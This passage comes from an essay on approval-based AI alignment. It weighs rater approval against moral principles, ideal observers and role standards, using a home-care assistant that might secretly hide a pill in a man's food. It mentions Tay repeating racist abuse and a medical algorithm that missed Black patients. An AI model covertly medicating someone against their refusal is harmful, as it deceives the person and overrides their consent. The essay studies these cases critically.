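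Having people rate actions avoids one fault of the mimetic systems that Kim and colleagues describe. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the messages people sent it on Twitter and was soon repeating racist abuse. Raters might have marked those replies down, because people disapprove of much that they and others do. But approval is still an attitude, and Kim and colleagues count survey results among the things a mimetic system copies.

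Some researchers would instead build moral principles into the machine. One such principle is that an agent must be able to rationally expect its plan to work even if everyone with the same reasons acted on them. Someone who steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it violates this principle, since shops would tighten their security if everyone did the same. Hiding a pill in someone's food because they would refuse it and won't notice seems to violate it too, because people would start checking their food.

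But the result depends on which reasons go into the test. A reason such as "because he can no longer understand what the pill is for" might pass. Someone also has to estimate what would happen if everyone acted the same way, and Kim and colleagues would allow opinion polls as a rough guide to that factual question.

In a workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that the mistake is in the design of current systems, which pursue values through proxies that are not themselves values and that fail when circumstances change. One of her examples is an algorithm meant to find the sickest patients, which predicted medical costs instead. It missed more than half of the Black patients it should have found, because they had received less care for the same illness. She proposes that systems process information about values directly and leave truly hard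 choices to people.

An approval rating is a better proxy than a medical bill, because a rater who gives hiding the pill a low score is already applying values such as honesty. But the network receives only the score, which doesn't show whether the rater objected to the dishonesty, the danger or the bad manners. The network's prediction for the next case therefore depends on a guess about which of these matters.

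### Approval under ideal conditions

According to ideal-observer theories, an action is right if an ideal judge would approve of it. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, the judge knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine how everyone is affected, has no personal stake or passions, and is consistent. If such a theory is true, V equals M for a rater who meets those conditions.

Considered approval is a weaker standard than this. It requires facts and long thought but not impartiality, which the frightened family lack. Developers could come closer to the ideal by choosing raters with no stake in the case, or by asking raters to imagine that they might turn out to be either the man or his daughter.

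Chang doubts that idealising people's preferences is enough. A narcissist could correct every factual mistake, reason flawlessly and still put himself first. One could also require the judge to respond properly to moral reasons, but then those reasons would determine what is right, and the judge's approval would just follow them. Firth's requirement that the judge be impartial already excludes the narcissist, but two impartial judges could still disagree about whether the man's freedom matters more than his health.

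Christiano's target is more modest. He writes in *Abstract approval-direction* that people might have to learn more than humanity yet knows, and become far wiser, before they could judge a whole future. Rating a single action requires only the facts the system has, but the family and the man already agree on the facts.

### Principles and roles

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, looks for fair principles that people could endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than for a true moral theory. Such principles might come from existing agreement (on human rights, for example), from what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, or from fair voting procedures.

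The man and his family might disagree about the pill but agree that an assistant should never secretly medicate someone who is able to refuse, since any of them could be the patient one day. Raters would then judge whether an action fits that principle, not whether they like the action. They could still disagree about whether the man was still "able to refuse", but that disagreement would be narrower.

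*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) objects to using preferences as the target at all. It argues that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values cannot be ranked on a single scale. It proposes that an AI system should meet standards that suit its role, negotiated by the people it affects. For the home-care assistant, this suggests asking raters "Would a good carer do this?" instead of "Do you approve?" The answers could differ, since a daughter who would hide the pill herself might still say that a good carer would not.

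A rating in answer to that question is still an approval rating, and the highest-approval rule can use it. The single score is still a problem, because a predictor that outputs one number places honesty and health on one scale even if they cannot be ranked that way.

### Conformity

Children learn from other people's disapproval, and may pick up their prejudices as a result. A machine that learned the same way would avoid whatever people frowned on, including actions that were right but unpopular. In a society that accepted slavery, a predictor trained on majority opinion would have given a low score to helping an enslaved person escape. Talat and colleagues point out that the abolition of slavery and the growing acceptance of gay people depended on people disagreeing with the accepted view.

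The highest-approval rule also exaggerates the majority's influence. Suppose 70 per cent of raters think an assistant should tell the family about every missed pill, and 30 per cent think it should keep the matter private. If human carers were split the same way, three clients in ten would have a carer who kept quiet. But if the predictor scores each action by the share of raters who approve, the assistant tells the family every time. People might then come to expect this, and the next round of ratings would seem to confirm the first.

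One reply is that approval can be evidence about what is right without defining it. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* makes this argument, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for shared principles in people's judgements of many cases. Such judgements are worth collecting whether there are moral truths or morality is a human construction. If there are moral truths, refining common judgements might gradually reveal them, much as science began with ordinary perception. If morality is a human construction, the same work shows what people share.

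Several people's disapproval is stronger evidence that an action is wrong if they judge independently. Suppose each person disapproves of 80 per cent of wrong actions and 20 per cent of acceptable ones, and that an action is as likely to be wrong as not. One person's disapproval raises the probability that it is wrong to 80 per cent. Three people's disapproval raises it to 98 per cent if they judge independently, but only to 80 per cent if they all repeat the same inherited opinion.

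Other considerations can also outweigh evidence. Rawls later argued that principles and judgements should correct each other, a method called reflective equilibrium. The highest-approval rule has no step for correcting the score, so it picks the same action whether its designers regard approval as evidence of what is right or as the definition of right. Designers who regard it as evidence have to add something that can overrule the score, such as Gert's rules in the second version of Delphi or the man's own refusal.
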